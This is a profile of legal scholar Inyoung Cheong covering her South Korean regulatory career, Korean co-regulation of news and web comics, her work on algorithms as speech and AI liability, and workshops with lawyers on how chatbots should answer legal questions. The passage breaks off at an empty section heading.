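# Inyoung Cheong: from Korean media regulation to AI law research at Washington and Princeton

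## Legal training and government work in South Korea, 2007–2019

Inyoung Cheong is a legal scholar who works on the law and governance of artificial intelligence. She studied art and economics in Seoul, then worked for the South Korean government from 2012 to 2019, first at the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator and later at the culture ministry. She also earned a master's degree in law during that time. In 2019 she began a PhD in law at the University of Washington, which she finished in 2024 with a dissertation on how governments, companies and the public might share the work of governing AI. Later that year she became a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. She lists the dates of that post as 2024–2026 in her March 2026 CV.

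Three terms recur in her research. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Co-regulation means that government and industry, or other private bodies, share the making and enforcing of rules. Co-design means designing a system or its rules together with its users, experts in its field or people it affects. In her dissertation, *Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance* (2024), Cheong distinguishes the two by scale. A single company or organisation uses co-design for its own system, whereas co-regulation produces standards for many services at once.

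### From art studies to administrative law

Cheong entered Hongik University in 2007 and left in 2012 with a BA in art studies and economics. The thesis, listed in Cheong's December 2025 CV as *Justice or Justice Sentiment? Examining Immanuel Kant and David Hume*, was about where moral judgement comes from. Hume traced it to feeling, arguing that people approve of just conduct because they sympathise with those who benefit from it. Kant thought that reason alone could establish what duty requires. In a May 2024 CV, Cheong gives the thesis a different title that includes "aesthetic judgment". This suggests how an art student came to the topic, since judgements of beauty also start from feeling, yet people argue over them as if there were a right answer.

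Cheong studied for a master's in law at Seoul National University from 2012 to 2018, a period that covered almost all of her government service. Her thesis was on whether dispute resolution by administrative agencies violates the right to a public trial.

The dissertation gives the example of someone who believes that a news article has defamed them. They can sue the newspaper or go to the Press Arbitration Commission, a quasi-judicial body for such disputes. The commission may well be the better route for the complainant, because its procedures require the editor-in-chief to attend and courts generally respect its decisions. But its members do not sit as a court, and the right to a trial is a right to have a court decide. If either side can reject an agency's decision and start afresh before a judge, the agency has only added an option. The right looks weaker if the decision binds the parties,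 if they must go through the agency before they can sue, or if judges defer to it so readily that the later trial is a formality.

Cheong presented the work to the Korea Society of Mediation in 2018. The question was closely related to her government work, since both of her employers were involved in settling or judging disputes outside the courts.

### The Korea Communications Commission, 2012–2016

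The Korea Communications Commission (KCC) oversaw broadcasting and telecommunications policy. Koo's newspaper profile of a later chairman, *Han Cheongcheon Leading the KCC with Expertise and Tenacity*, described intense conflicts of interest and strong political influence around the chairman's job. The Act that established the commission provided some protection from political pressure. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2020) edition has separate articles on the guaranteed status of members and on a ban on holding other offices at the same time. By November 2025, the regulator had been renamed the Korea Media and Communications Commission, according to MLex's *South Korea taps Yonsei law professor to lead communications regulator* (2025).

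Cheong was a deputy director there. Her Princeton CITP profile, *Inyoung Cheong*, describes this and the later ministry post as "senior policymaker" roles, which slightly overstates a rank below director and director general. The details of her work come from her own CVs, and no independent source confirms the figures.

Cheong reports preparing more than 200 statements over four years on bills before the National Assembly. Each explained, in the commission's name, how a bill would affect fundamental rights such as freedom of the press, privacy and access to essential communication services. She also reports drafting over 20 bills and regulatory amendments, more than 10 of which became law. For these she ran the notice-and-comment process, in which an agency publishes a draft and takes objections before finalizing the text, and assessed how the new rules would affect those who had to follow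 them. The Korean publications on her home page include an article on the 2013–2014 amendments to the Broadcasting Act, which is consistent with this account.

She also led the licensing of EBS2, a second public television channel from South Korea's educational broadcaster. The broadcaster gave her a public service award in 2016, which supports the claim that she mattered to the launch, though it was not a neutral judge of the official who had handled its licence. In May 2024 Cheong described part of this work as "safety and legal assessments", but by March 2026 she was calling the same task a "sociotechnical impact assessment", a term from her current field.

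The last item is an investigation of deceptive advertising by major news organisations, which ended in fines, according to the 2024 CV. In 2016, Cheong published a Korean article on how the commission had judged such advertising. The subject came up again some years later when she interviewed people in the news business for her research. Undisclosed sponsored content was one of the problems that the industry's own ethics bodies had failed to control.

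### The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, 2016–2019

At the ministry, again as deputy director, Cheong moved from regulating media companies to funding creative ones. She wrote an investment plan for 2018–2022 covering AI and virtual and augmented reality in the creative industries. By her account, the plan raised the relevant budget from $100 million to a record $200 million. She also reports securing $10 million from the National Assembly for a project at the National Museum of Korea and ranking in the top 1% of more than 1,000 employees in a performance review.

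Cheong's work on the Artist Welfare Act is more relevant to what she did later. She was responsible for carrying out the Act, which she describes as the first law of its kind in the world. Under it, the ministry provided health care, childcare and housing to creators. Deciding who legally counted as an artist was difficult because many artists have no employer to vouch for them, and Cheong worked on simplifying both that check and the delivery of benefits. She also set up legal clinics and low-fee procedures for resolving disputes between creators and online platforms. This returned her to the subject of her master's thesis, now as an official who wanted a cheap alternative to court.

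All of this work was regulatory, legislative and administrative. It called for legal skill, but Cheong was not acting as an attorney for clients, and none of the CVs she issued between May 2024 and March 2026 lists a bar admission or a job at a law firm. They do list her as a legal intern at a US federal agency in 2022, legal director of the Seattle chapter of a Korean-American scientists' association, and a board member of the Korean American Bar Association of Washington, but none of these roles is evidence of a licence to practise. A CV can omit things, but a legal academic would have little reason to leave out a licence. It is therefore accurate to call her a former regulator, but there is no support for calling her a former practising lawyer.

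### How South Korea shares the regulation of online content

Cheong later researched the Korean system, giving conference talks on it in 2022 and 2023. A chapter of her dissertation compares co-regulation in online news and web comics. She interviewed 15 people between September 2021 and March 2022: four journalists and comic artists, four platform executives, four people who sat on or ran co-regulatory boards, and three government officials. She found some of them through her old ministry network. This helped her reach people in a field where several interviewees feared being identified, but it also means that the evidence comes from insiders, with no ordinary readers among the interviewees.

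Article 21 of South Korea's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and rules out censorship, but it also prohibits speech that violates other people's honour or rights or undermines public morals. This prohibition lets the state regulate content in ways that American officials mostly cannot under the First Amendment, which bars government in the United States from abridging freedom of speech.

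Much of this power lies with the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which is separate from the similarly named KCC, Cheong's former employer. The Standards Commission reviews online content and can order the blocking of material that it considers illegal, including defamation, content dangerous to young people and threats to national security. A decree under the Act that governs the KCC sets rules on the Standards Commission's composition and the information it reviews (KLRI, 2018). Internet companies block and delete content mainly in response to its orders, according to *South Korea*, a country report by the US democracy monitor Freedom House. Co-regulation covers areas where the state has refrained from using this power directly or has agreed to let others act first.

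Online news is in the first position. The Standards Commission has no jurisdiction over news articles, a legacy of the turn away from the censorship of the authoritarian decades. Two industry bodies handle complaints instead: the Press Ethics Commission, with 214 member organisations in 2024, and the Internet Newspapers Committee, with 833 smaller online publishers. News associations run both, and the culture ministry pays them 7.5 billion won a year. (Cheong converts this to about $600,000. At the exchange rate she uses elsewhere it would be about $6 million, so one of the two figures is off by a factor of ten.)

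The Press Ethics Commission's results are weak. It can impose penalties of up to 10 million won, about $8,000, but has consistently declined to. Of the 3,024 decisions that Cheong tallies for 2018 to 2022, 2,989 were cautions. One veteran reporter told her that editors often ignored the commission's letters and sometimes did not pass them on to the journalist. People with a serious grievance go to court or to the Press Arbitration Commission. Another journalist had faced damages claims of more than 1 billion won. Small successes included less graphic reporting of suicide and better handling of election polls.

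In 2012 the Standards Commission told web comic platforms to restrict minors' access to violent comics, and artists protested on a large scale. The two sides then signed a self-regulation agreement, which led to the Advisory Council on Webtoon Content, run by the comic artists' association and funded by the platforms. Cheong dates the council's founding to 2017 in one passage, but in another she describes a 2016 agreement followed by three years of preparation.

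The Standards Commission now forwards complaints about comics to the council. The council checks each comic against its guidelines and advises the platform, for instance to raise the age rating or to close the comic to minors. The platform discusses the advice with the artist, makes the changes they agree on and reports back. The council has also replaced the choice between "all ages" and "adults only" with four ratings, based on a checklist that covers, for example, whether violence is realistic, continuous or easy to imitate. Platforms sometimes object but mostly comply, and one executive said the detailed criteria had made ratings easier to predict.

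Cheong explains why the comics system worked better than the news one using a model of collaborative governance by the public policy scholars Ansell and Gash, which covers the history between the parties, the design of the forum, its leadership and how trust is built. Comic artists and platforms need each other, since artists seldom have their own means of distribution. Newspapers have their own websites and resent the platforms for taking their readers. The comics council is also the only practical place to contest a rating, and participants know that the Standards Commission can step in if the council fails. Ansell and Gash call this the "shadow of the state". The news bodies face no similar prospect of state intervention, and press freedom makes it hard to introduce one.

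This explanation is plausible, but the two industries differ in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible. One official's simpler explanation was that people can agree fairly quickly on whether a drawing is too explicit for children, while deciding whether a news report is false takes investigation and starts a political fight. The verdict on comics also relies largely on artists and platforms being satisfied. A director at the Standards Commission worried that the council was growing too lenient, and an artist who draws adult comics found its standards too strict.

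A harder objection is that an arrangement that depends on a censor in the background may not really be voluntary. Cheong acknowledges the legal problem by citing an American case from the 1970s, in which television writers and producers challenged a "family viewing" policy. The court found that government pressure lay behind the policy, and it barred the broadcasters' association from enforcing it. A US court could do the same to a Korean-style council for comics. Cheong's additions to the Ansell and Gash model start with this problem. She wants courts and policymakers to settle what the law permits before anyone builds a co-regulatory body, and then asks for secure funding, real enforcement and help for members who cannot afford to comply.

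Other observers are less comfortable with the state's role in the Korean system. *Proactive State Involvement and Institutional Layering in Social Media Regulation* (Yu, 2025) draws on more than 12 years of experience in state and industry regulation and argues that state-led bodies policing defamation and social disorder can end up restricting political speech. Yu also finds market-based regulation seriously flawed and proposes an independent regulator. Freedom House has reported fines, revoked licences and office raids against online outlets that criticised the government. Cheong's comparison covers little of this because comics rarely threaten anyone in power and the news bodies are so weak.

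Pressure for direct legal control of news has continued. In August 2021 lawmakers advanced an amendment that would have let courts order punitive damages against internet news services for "false or manipulated" content, but they postponed it the next month after a backlash, according to Freedom House. (Cheong dates the episode to 2020.) Journalists responded by promising to repair their co-regulatory bodies or build a better one, with platforms helping to enforce decisions, and in 2024 they were still debating how. By October 2025 the phrase was back in proposed revisions to the Network Act, the main statute on online services. These would make large platforms handle complaints about "false or manipulated information" and remove offending content, according to *Proposed Amendments to Korea’s Network Act to Control Content* (2025), a paper by CCIA, a US technology trade association that opposes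 the proposal and considers the term too vague.

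## The Washington doctorate, 2019–2024: free speech and liability for AI

In 2019 Cheong moved from Korea, where the state can order a website to delete a post, to the University of Washington. The US government mostly lacks that power, and in much of her doctoral research she studied what American law can still do about algorithms and AI within that limit.

### A law PhD with a computer scientist as adviser

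Cheong's adviser, Tadayoshi Kohno, is a computer scientist who studies security and privacy. He also chaired her dissertation committee. Two other members, Ryan Calo and Hugh Spitzer, taught law. Calo specializes in technology law, and Cheong later used Spitzer's teaching on professional ethics in her work on AI legal advice. The committee also included Amy X. Zhang, a computer scientist who studies online communities, and Benjamin Mako Hill, a communication scholar who represented the university's Graduate School.

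In her acknowledgements, Cheong credits Calo with helping her structure the dissertation and combine legal research with studies of science and technology in society. She learned from Zhang how to write for academics in other fields. Kohno's influence is clearest in her method. Security researchers often begin by imagining how a system could go wrong and who would get hurt, an exercise called threat modelling. Cheong used a version of it to decide which legal questions to ask about AI.

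She belonged to three labs. The Tech Policy Lab, which Calo and Kohno co-directed with others, brings together people from law, information science and computer science to work on policy for new technologies. A Fulbright scholarship and a South Korean government grant covered the first two years of her PhD, and the Tech Policy Lab helped pay for the last three. Kohno's Security and Privacy Research Lab looks for weaknesses in computer systems and ways to limit the harm they cause. Zhang's Social Futures Lab designs and studies systems for online discussion and collaboration. Cheong worked with Zhang on an OpenAI-funded project about public input into AI. She also collaborated with Aylin Caliskan of the Information School, who studies bias in language models.

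Cheong did two internships, in the summers of 2021 and 2022 according to her March 2026 CV. At the United Nations she set up a partnership programme with South Korean local governments. At the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, she researched automated government decisions and when agency heads should step aside from a case. In 2023 she taught a seminar on technology law and public policy to 25 law students.

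She also wrote three Korean-language articles on what followed Facebook's 2016 data breach: California's 2018 privacy statute, consumer class actions in federal courts, and the Federal Trade Commission's five-billion-dollar settlement with the company. (The first is dated 2019 in Cheong's *My Story* and 2020 in her CV.) Her later proposals for AI also rely mainly on a new statute, private lawsuits and a regulator. Christopher Mims of the *Wall Street Journal* interviewed her in February 2023 about generative AI and fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent, but her main articles from this period are about harms other than copyright infringement.

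### When an algorithm counts as speech

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so someone whom ChatGPT refuses to answer has no free speech claim against OpenAI. But a company can use the amendment to challenge a law. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Most laws fail this test, so a law's survival often depends on whether what it regulates counts as speech.

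Florida and Texas raised this question in 2021 with laws against what their legislators saw as bias against conservatives on social media. Florida restricted platforms' power to ban political candidates, while Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association representing the platforms, argued that choosing what to show is speech, as it is for a newspaper editor. In May 2022 one federal appeals court agreed and found the main parts of Florida's law probably unconstitutional. Later that year another court rejected the argument in the Texas case, partly because platforms rely heavily on algorithms, as Reason reported.

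Cheong (2023), in *Freedom of Algorithmic Expression*, proposed three conditions for treating an algorithm as speech:

1. The company designed it to communicate messages.
2. Those messages carry ideas or feelings, beyond purely operational matters.
3. They represent the company's own standpoint.

A system that demotes racist posts because the company condemns racism would meet all three conditions. A program that picks the nearest server for a video would not, because it communicates nothing. A feed that ranks posts only by how likely the user is to click on them is harder to classify, because the company chose that goal but the choice does not obviously express a view. Cheong thought that platforms often design their algorithms to express their values and identity, and that such algorithms are speech.

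Under current doctrine this would put most regulation in serious doubt. She then argued against the doctrine. The Supreme Court, she wrote, had come to treat all speech as calling for strict scrutiny. Before the 1970s, its decisions gave weight to the democratic value of the speech, whether a forum was replaceable, and social and economic inequality among speakers and audiences. If courts considered those factors again, the platforms' market dominance and their effects on children or political polarization could justify rules requiring more transparent algorithms, even if those rules restricted the companies' speech. This remedy is milder than the one Texas chose, because a transparency rule makes a platform explain its ranking without telling it which posts to carry.

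The Supreme Court reviewed both state laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly applied the test for striking down a whole law. *First Amendment Governance* points out that the decision still gave some guidance on what governments may do. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's enforcement of its own content rules as expression, and it rejected the idea that Texas could interfere to correct a supposed political bias.

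Cheong's three conditions fit this ruling fairly well. A platform that enforces its community guidelines meets all of them, and she had predicted that the Court would favour the platforms. The majority left open how to treat algorithms that only follow users' behaviour, in a footnote that Zhao discusses in *TikTok After Moody*. Cheong's third condition is a reason to treat those algorithms differently, because a feed that just tracks clicks may not represent the company's standpoint. According to Daily Journal's *Is an algorithmic feed speech?*, federal Judge Davila has since similarly questioned whether using "number-crunching" to predict what people like is expression at all, and refused the platforms a preliminary injunction.

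*Moody* is less helpful to her argument for regulation, which relies heavily on inequality between speakers, because the majority would not let a state rebalance private speech. The majority did not rule out transparency rules, though. Cheong thinks an algorithm can be speech and still be open to regulation. The law professor Francesca Procaccini and the computer scientist Wendy K. Tam take a similar position in an article summarised in Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*. They would protect algorithms that shape content but still allow tort claims and rules that give users more control.

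Any test based on what a company meant to express is hard to apply to machine learning systems, because engineers train them on examples and may not know what they will do with a new post. In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) argue that output is speech only if the speaker knows what it is saying, which rules out machine learning. Cheong's conditions would probably protect a trained filter as long as the company built it to apply the company's values. Chatbots seem harder to fit under her third condition, since the same chatbot will argue either side of a question on request. She wrote about generative AI and the First Amendment in a later article.

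### Who could sue over harm from AI

Her next project took the perspective of people harmed by AI. Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno presented an early version at a machine learning conference in 2023 and posted a full draft that August, titled *Is the U.S. Legal System Ready for AI's Challenges to Human Values?* (2023). In the published version, *Safeguarding human values* (2024), they concluded that the U.S. legal system was not ready.

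The authors began with a workshop of Cheong, Kohno and eight colleagues, whose fields were computer security, machine learning, language processing and law. The group listed possible uses of AI, the people each use would affect, the data it would need and its good and bad effects. The authors sorted the answers into themes and wrote five fictional cases, which they revised as Cheong did preliminary legal research on each. She then worked through the possible claims as a lawyer would, looking up the relevant law and applying it to the facts. Three outside legal experts each commented once.

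The authors rated seven kinds of legal claim in each case. Of the 35 ratings, 26 were "unlikely" and nine were "maybe".

| Fictional product | What happens | Claims rated "maybe" |
|---|---|---|
| FancyEdu | Only rich school districts can afford a very effective AI tutor | None |
| SecretEdu | A free AI tutor turns students against LGBTQIA+ people, and some become violent | Product liability |
| Argumenta | Online communities tune a writing tool on their own posts, and it produces attacks on particular people | Defamation, privacy |
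| MemoryMate | A user becomes obsessed with a replica of a former partner and self-harms | Product liability, privacy, emotional distress |
| MemoryMate+ | The replica also offers sex, without the former partner's knowledge | Privacy, emotional distress, deepfake law |

SecretEdu shows how the claims fail. The tutor teaches well, and almost every student in town uses it. It never defames anyone in particular, but it encourages distrust of LGBTQIA+ people. Some students later attack people at a parade and go to jail. The victims can sue the students for battery, but the article is about whether they can also hold the company liable.

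A constitutional claim fails because the company is private. Civil rights statutes bind some private businesses, but an app is probably not a "public accommodation" such as a restaurant, nor an educational programme in the legal sense. Using publicly funded training data would not make the company a recipient of public money. Defamation requires a false statement about an individual or a very small group, which one case put at fewer than 25 people, so a statement about LGBTQIA+ people as a whole would not qualify.

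The remaining route, product liability (the law on defective products), is the most promising because someone suffered physical injury. The closest precedent Cheong and colleagues found concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on photos and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously. A court allowed a claim over the filter's design, and a later ruling found that Snapchat could reasonably have foreseen the danger. But a speed filter rewards one specific dangerous act. The parade victims would have to prove, without knowing how the tutor worked, that its bias caused the attacks rather than the students' families, friends or own opinions.

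All these ratings assume that Section 230 does not apply. This 1996 provision protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The authors argue that it does not cover chatbots, because a chatbot composes its own answers. The provision's two original sponsors take the same view of ChatGPT. The authors admit that courts have read Section 230 broadly, for instance by applying it to Google's automated summary of court cases, which contained a false accusation. If courts extended it to chatbots, even some of the nine "maybes" would disappear.

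Two kinds of state law fared better. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as voice prints, and California lets people sue over sexual deepfakes made without their consent. Both laws specify the forbidden conduct in advance, so victims do not have to prove the extent of the harm or trace how it happened. But the laws help only the people they cover in those states.

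The article's proposed "Responsible AI Legal Framework" is meant to generalize this kind of protection. Congress would create new statutory rights, as it did with civil rights law in the 1960s. Regulators would require impact assessments and outside audits before a system's release, and monitoring afterwards. If harm still occurred, courts could presume that the AI system caused it unless the company showed otherwise. A company could defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and followed good industry practice. The presumption is modeled on a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission has since dropped.

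More radically, Cheong and colleagues propose reconsidering the rule that constitutional rights bind only the state. They argue that large companies can now threaten people's freedom much as governments once did. They accept that changing such an old doctrine would be difficult, but say less about the possible consequences. If the First Amendment bound OpenAI, a user could challenge ChatGPT's refusal to write racist propaganda as censorship, and companies might find it harder to build the safeguards proposed in the rest of the framework.

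### Objections and later lawsuits

The article is most open to criticism for its tendency to treat a lost case as a gap in the law. A newspaper that spent years encouraging the same distrust of gay people as SecretEdu would not normally be liable for a reader's violence either, because American courts have deliberately protected hateful opinion short of incitement. FancyEdu is an even odder example. The article counts it among the cases in which the law cannot hold an AI company accountable, although FancyEdu's maker did nothing wrong and the students sue the state of Washington. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects more broadly to the idea that law must be braced against new technology.

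The best reply is that evidence is harder to get when AI is involved. Anyone can read an old newspaper, but an AI tutor may tell every student something different, and the company controls most of the information about how it works. This is a good argument for giving victims access to records or shifting the burden of proof, but a weaker one for creating new liability for the opinions themselves. The authors also chose their five invented cases to bring out threats to people's values, so the cases can't show how often victims would lose.

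Real lawsuits have since tested parts of the analysis. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which resembles the MemoryMate case, a Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability and negligence claims to proceed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. "Maybe" was a reasonable rating for such a claim, but the case also suggests that existing law gives victims more leverage than the article's conclusion implies.

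Defamation claims have fared worse than the article might suggest. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against a named radio host, so the case avoided the problem that defeats the SecretEdu claim. A Georgia court still ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Cheong and her co-authors had cited the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's view that such disclaimers would not be enough.

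The judge's hesitation over speech in *Garcia* points to a gap in the article's ratings, which set Section 230 aside but do not work through a First Amendment defence, although Cheong had argued only a year earlier that algorithms can be speech. Technology companies now use that idea against injury claims. In *Patterson v. Meta*, CCIA and another trade association told New York's highest court that social media feeds are protected speech. Cheong could answer from her 2023 article that speech can still be regulated, but this would work only if courts accept her older approach to the First Amendment.

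Cheong and Kohno disclosed outside ties in *Safeguarding human values*. Cheong was still a South Korean government employee, on unpaid leave, and Kohno sat on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The article cites a piece by the group among the calls for caution about AI regulation, so Kohno's board seat did not obviously push him towards the article's conclusions.

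### The dissertation

Cheong defended her dissertation, *Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance*, in 2024, and the UW Security Lab announced the result the next day in *Congratulations Inyoung Cheong on her PhD Defense!* The dissertation includes the liability article only as an appendix. In the main chapters, she moves from what courts can do after an injury to who should write the rules beforehand. She argues that neither top-down regulation nor a free market can cope with AI, and that existing theories of public participation are often too idealistic to put into practice.

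One of the models she reviews is Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks arrangements by how much power they give the public. Cheong argues for choosing the kind and amount of participation to suit the problem, rather than assuming that a higher rung is better, because people differ in what they know, what they want and how much time they have.

Co-design covers one system and co-regulation covers many, so each can make up for a weakness of the other. A company might ask lawyers how its legal chatbot should answer a tenant facing eviction, but a competitor could ignore their advice. Co-regulation could make the advice binding on both companies, with an industry-wide body to enforce it. Co-design can give that body detailed knowledge of what good answers look like in a particular profession, which it would otherwise lack.

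Cheong studies co-design and co-regulation separately in the dissertation. The evidence on co-design comes from workshops with lawyers about AI legal advice, and the evidence on co-regulation comes from the Korean news and web comics industries, where it covered online content, not AI. How well a regulator could apply a standard developed in a workshop is therefore still untested. Cheong also warns that sharing responsibility can blur accountability. If a company, a panel of lawyers and a regulator have all helped to write a rule for a chatbot, a user harmed by following the chatbot's advice may find that each blames the others.

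## Bringing lawyers and the public into AI policy, 2023–2026

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered grants for experiments in letting people outside the company help decide how AI models should behave. Cheong and Amy X. Zhang won $100,000. According to Cheong's CV, OpenAI chose 10 teams from more than 860 applications. Their team used the grant to study what a chatbot should do when someone asks it for legal advice.

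### Examples for when principles are too vague

A company can write down general principles and train its model to follow them, a method Anthropic uses with Claude and calls constitutional AI. But a principle such as "be fair" does not determine what a model should say to a tenant who has stopped paying rent because the heating is broken.

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed supplementing principles with a collection of specific questions, each with a judgement on which kinds of answer are acceptable. A model facing a new question could look for similar ones, as a judge looks for precedents. Cheong was the third of five authors. The paper contrasts Hume's wariness of stretching general principles too far with Kant's universal maxims. Cheong had compared the same two philosophers in her undergraduate thesis.

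The team began with 33 real questions. In one, the owner of a free mobile game that carries ads and sells user data asked what the company's legal strategy should be. Lawyers then named facts that would change their view of a good answer, such as whether children play the game. Next, GPT-4 wrote variations on the question. In one the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the game company. The paper also describes a final step, in which members of the public would rate possible answers to each version and correct any variations that made no sense, but it reports no ratings.

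Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that examples could make a model more predictable, because its makers would show it what fairness means in practice instead of relying on whatever the model takes the word to mean. Caputo, who later began working with the team, also cites a difficulty raised by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A father takes off his hat in church to teach his son to do the same, but the boy can't tell from watching which details to copy. The lawyers' list of relevant facts partly solves this by specifying what the model should look at.

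When Caputo wrote the paper, nobody had yet used the approach to train a model. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), which Chen and Zhang wrote without Cheong, describes a way to use precedents without training. A person or a prompted model finds related past cases, selects the ones that count as precedents and bases a decision on them.

### Twenty legal experts and 33 questions

The team reported the lawyers' views in a separate paper with Cheong as first author, *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024). It describes seven online workshops held in August 2023, although *Case Repositories* reports six. The 20 participants were 12 attorneys, four law faculty members, three law students and a researcher. Half of them had less than five years' legal experience.

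The questions came from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice and from cases known to a practising attorney on the team, and covered problems such as divorce, housing, employment disputes and criminal charges. Each participant received 20 questions at random, picked a few, and had 10 to 15 minutes to choose the best type of answer and note the reasons. The group then discussed its choices for about half an hour. In this method, called case-based deliberation, people judge concrete examples and researchers draw general rules from their reasons.

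The researchers offered seven types of answer, from the most cautious to the boldest:

1. Warn that the question may break the content policy.
2. Refuse and suggest a professional.
3. Express sympathy, then refuse.
4. List relevant laws without giving an opinion.
5. Help the user work through the question, asking for missing facts.
6. Help the user think through possible outcomes.
7. Recommend what to do.

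Nobody chose the content warning and few chose a recommendation. Most votes went to the answers in between, which give people information or help them work out what to ask. Cheong and colleagues sorted the participants' reasons into 25 considerations in four groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 9 | Location, legal knowledge, money and time, reliability of their account |
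| The question | 9 | Existing contracts, other people involved, what is at stake, criminal or civil law |
| The AI system | 5 | Accuracy, awareness of context, confidentiality, accountability, bias |
| The effects | 2 | Effects on the user, effects on others |

(These numbers follow the paper's diagram. Its text counts eight considerations about the user because it treats belonging to a vulnerable group as part of identity.)

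Some of what the lawyers knew would be hard to find in a statute. One lawyer described a religious federal judge in Washington state and advised Christian defendants to open their sentencing hearings before him with a little prayer.

### A tax question worked through

Most participants were comfortable with a chatbot giving legal information but not a legal opinion, which applies the law to someone's situation. For example, a chatbot gives information when it says that drunk driving is illegal in Washington, but an opinion when it says that a particular person who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking could be guilty of it.

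Cheong and colleagues explain the difference using IRAC (issue, rule, analysis, conclusion), a standard format for legal analysis. In their example, the user and the user's mother sit on the board of an advertising company incorporated in Delaware. They sometimes travel to meet potential advertisers, and the user asks whether the company can deduct the cost from its taxes.

The issue is whether these trips are deductible. The rule is that a company may deduct "ordinary and necessary" business expenses, but disguising a holiday as work could be fraud. A chatbot can explain the issue and the rule without giving an opinion. It gives an opinion if it goes on to the analysis (the company needs such meetings to win business, and the travellers had almost no time to enjoy themselves) or the conclusion (the trips are deductible, provided the company keeps records).

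But the user never mentioned free time. The researchers added that fact to complete their example, and a chatbot that gave a verdict immediately might make the same assumption. The chatbot would do better to ask what the two of them did on the trips.

The rest of the framework raises further problems. The company is incorporated in Delaware but may operate elsewhere, so other states' laws may matter. Participants singled out tax as a field where even experienced attorneys have to make judgement calls. If the trip was really a holiday, the user may also be typing evidence of fraud into a chat that a court could later order the AI company to hand over.

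Many participants liked the idea of a chatbot that asks follow-up questions, because lawyers spend much of a first meeting asking them. One objected that choosing which facts matter already takes legal judgement: "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

The University of Washington's blog post about the project, *To Advise or Not to Advise?*, gives an example of how follow-up questions could miss something important. A drunk-driving conviction could lead to deportation for someone with DACA status, which protects some people brought to the United States as children. That would completely change how a lawyer approached a plea bargain, but a participant thought it unrealistic to expect a chatbot to ask about DACA whenever someone mentioned drunk driving. A rule to ask about immigration status in every criminal case would solve this particular problem, and a workshop with lawyers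 is a good way to discover the need for one.

Participants also disagreed about how much AI should help with legal questions. Some opposed any role for it, while others thought it could give more people access to the law. Those who used AI more in daily life tended to prefer bolder answers, but the evidence for this pattern is weak because the statistical model as a whole missed the usual 5% significance threshold and was based on only 20 people.

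### Licences, confidentiality and liability

US states prohibit people without a licence from giving legal advice, an offence known as the unauthorized practice of law. The line between information and opinion matters so much to lawyers partly because the authorities have not historically punished people under these laws for providing only information. In Texas, for instance, court staff may explain how to file a small claim but may not advise whether it would be better than an ordinary civil action.

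It is not always clear what counts as unauthorized practice of law. In a 1966 Connecticut case, a court found that even publishing a booklet about trusts and tax did. One workshop participant thought that uncontrolled AI advice already did too, because AI companies are not bound by lawyers' duties.

Confidentiality is a separate problem, because the law generally protects what people tell their lawyers from disclosure in court, but not what they tell a chatbot. Running the model on the user's own computer would probably not help, since the other side could still demand the record. The participants' favourite solution, a chatbot that asks good follow-up questions, makes this risk worse because it will also collect more damaging facts.

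A client can sue a lawyer for negligence over wrong advice, even if it was only an informal suggestion. AI companies use their terms of service to put the risk on the user. Cheong and colleagues suggest that a company could instead build a tool closer to a private lawyer, one that serves a single party and comes with promises about confidentiality and liability.

### People who cannot afford a lawyer

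A cautious chatbot may protect users from bad advice, but it can also leave them with no help at all. The researchers took many of their questions from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for legal help, presumably in many cases because they can't afford a lawyer. A chatbot looks risky compared with a good lawyer, but for people whose alternative is Reddit, one that explains the rule and then refuses to apply it may leave out the most useful part.

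The study could not settle this because the researchers asked lawyers and not their clients, and did not follow what happened to anyone who took a chatbot's advice. Lawyers also have an interest in keeping legal advice for lawyers. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out clients and that critics blame unauthorized-practice rules for making legal help less affordable. Participants also warned that advice can serve people badly if it assumes money or time they don't have. This counts against refusal, because "see a lawyer" often makes that assumption.

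The answers that participants preferred are a reasonable compromise for someone with time to prepare. A tenant who knows which law applies and which documents matter will get more from a short appointment at a legal clinic. But these answers are less useful to someone who has an eviction hearing the next day and no appointment, and who needs to know what to do.

The sample also limits what the study can establish. Eighteen of the 20 participants were based in the United States. Nineteen judged only two questions each and the other judged four, for a total of 42 judgements. That is enough to find considerations that researchers had missed, but not to measure how lawyers in general would answer. The paper also does not explain how much each consideration should change a chatbot's response.

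The participants were also reacting to the models of 2023. Cheong and her co-authors expected the considerations about AI capability to become outdated fastest, and much better models have since weakened some of the objections about accuracy. Greater capability does not, however, make conversations with a model confidential or give users someone to sue.

### Company policies and a test case

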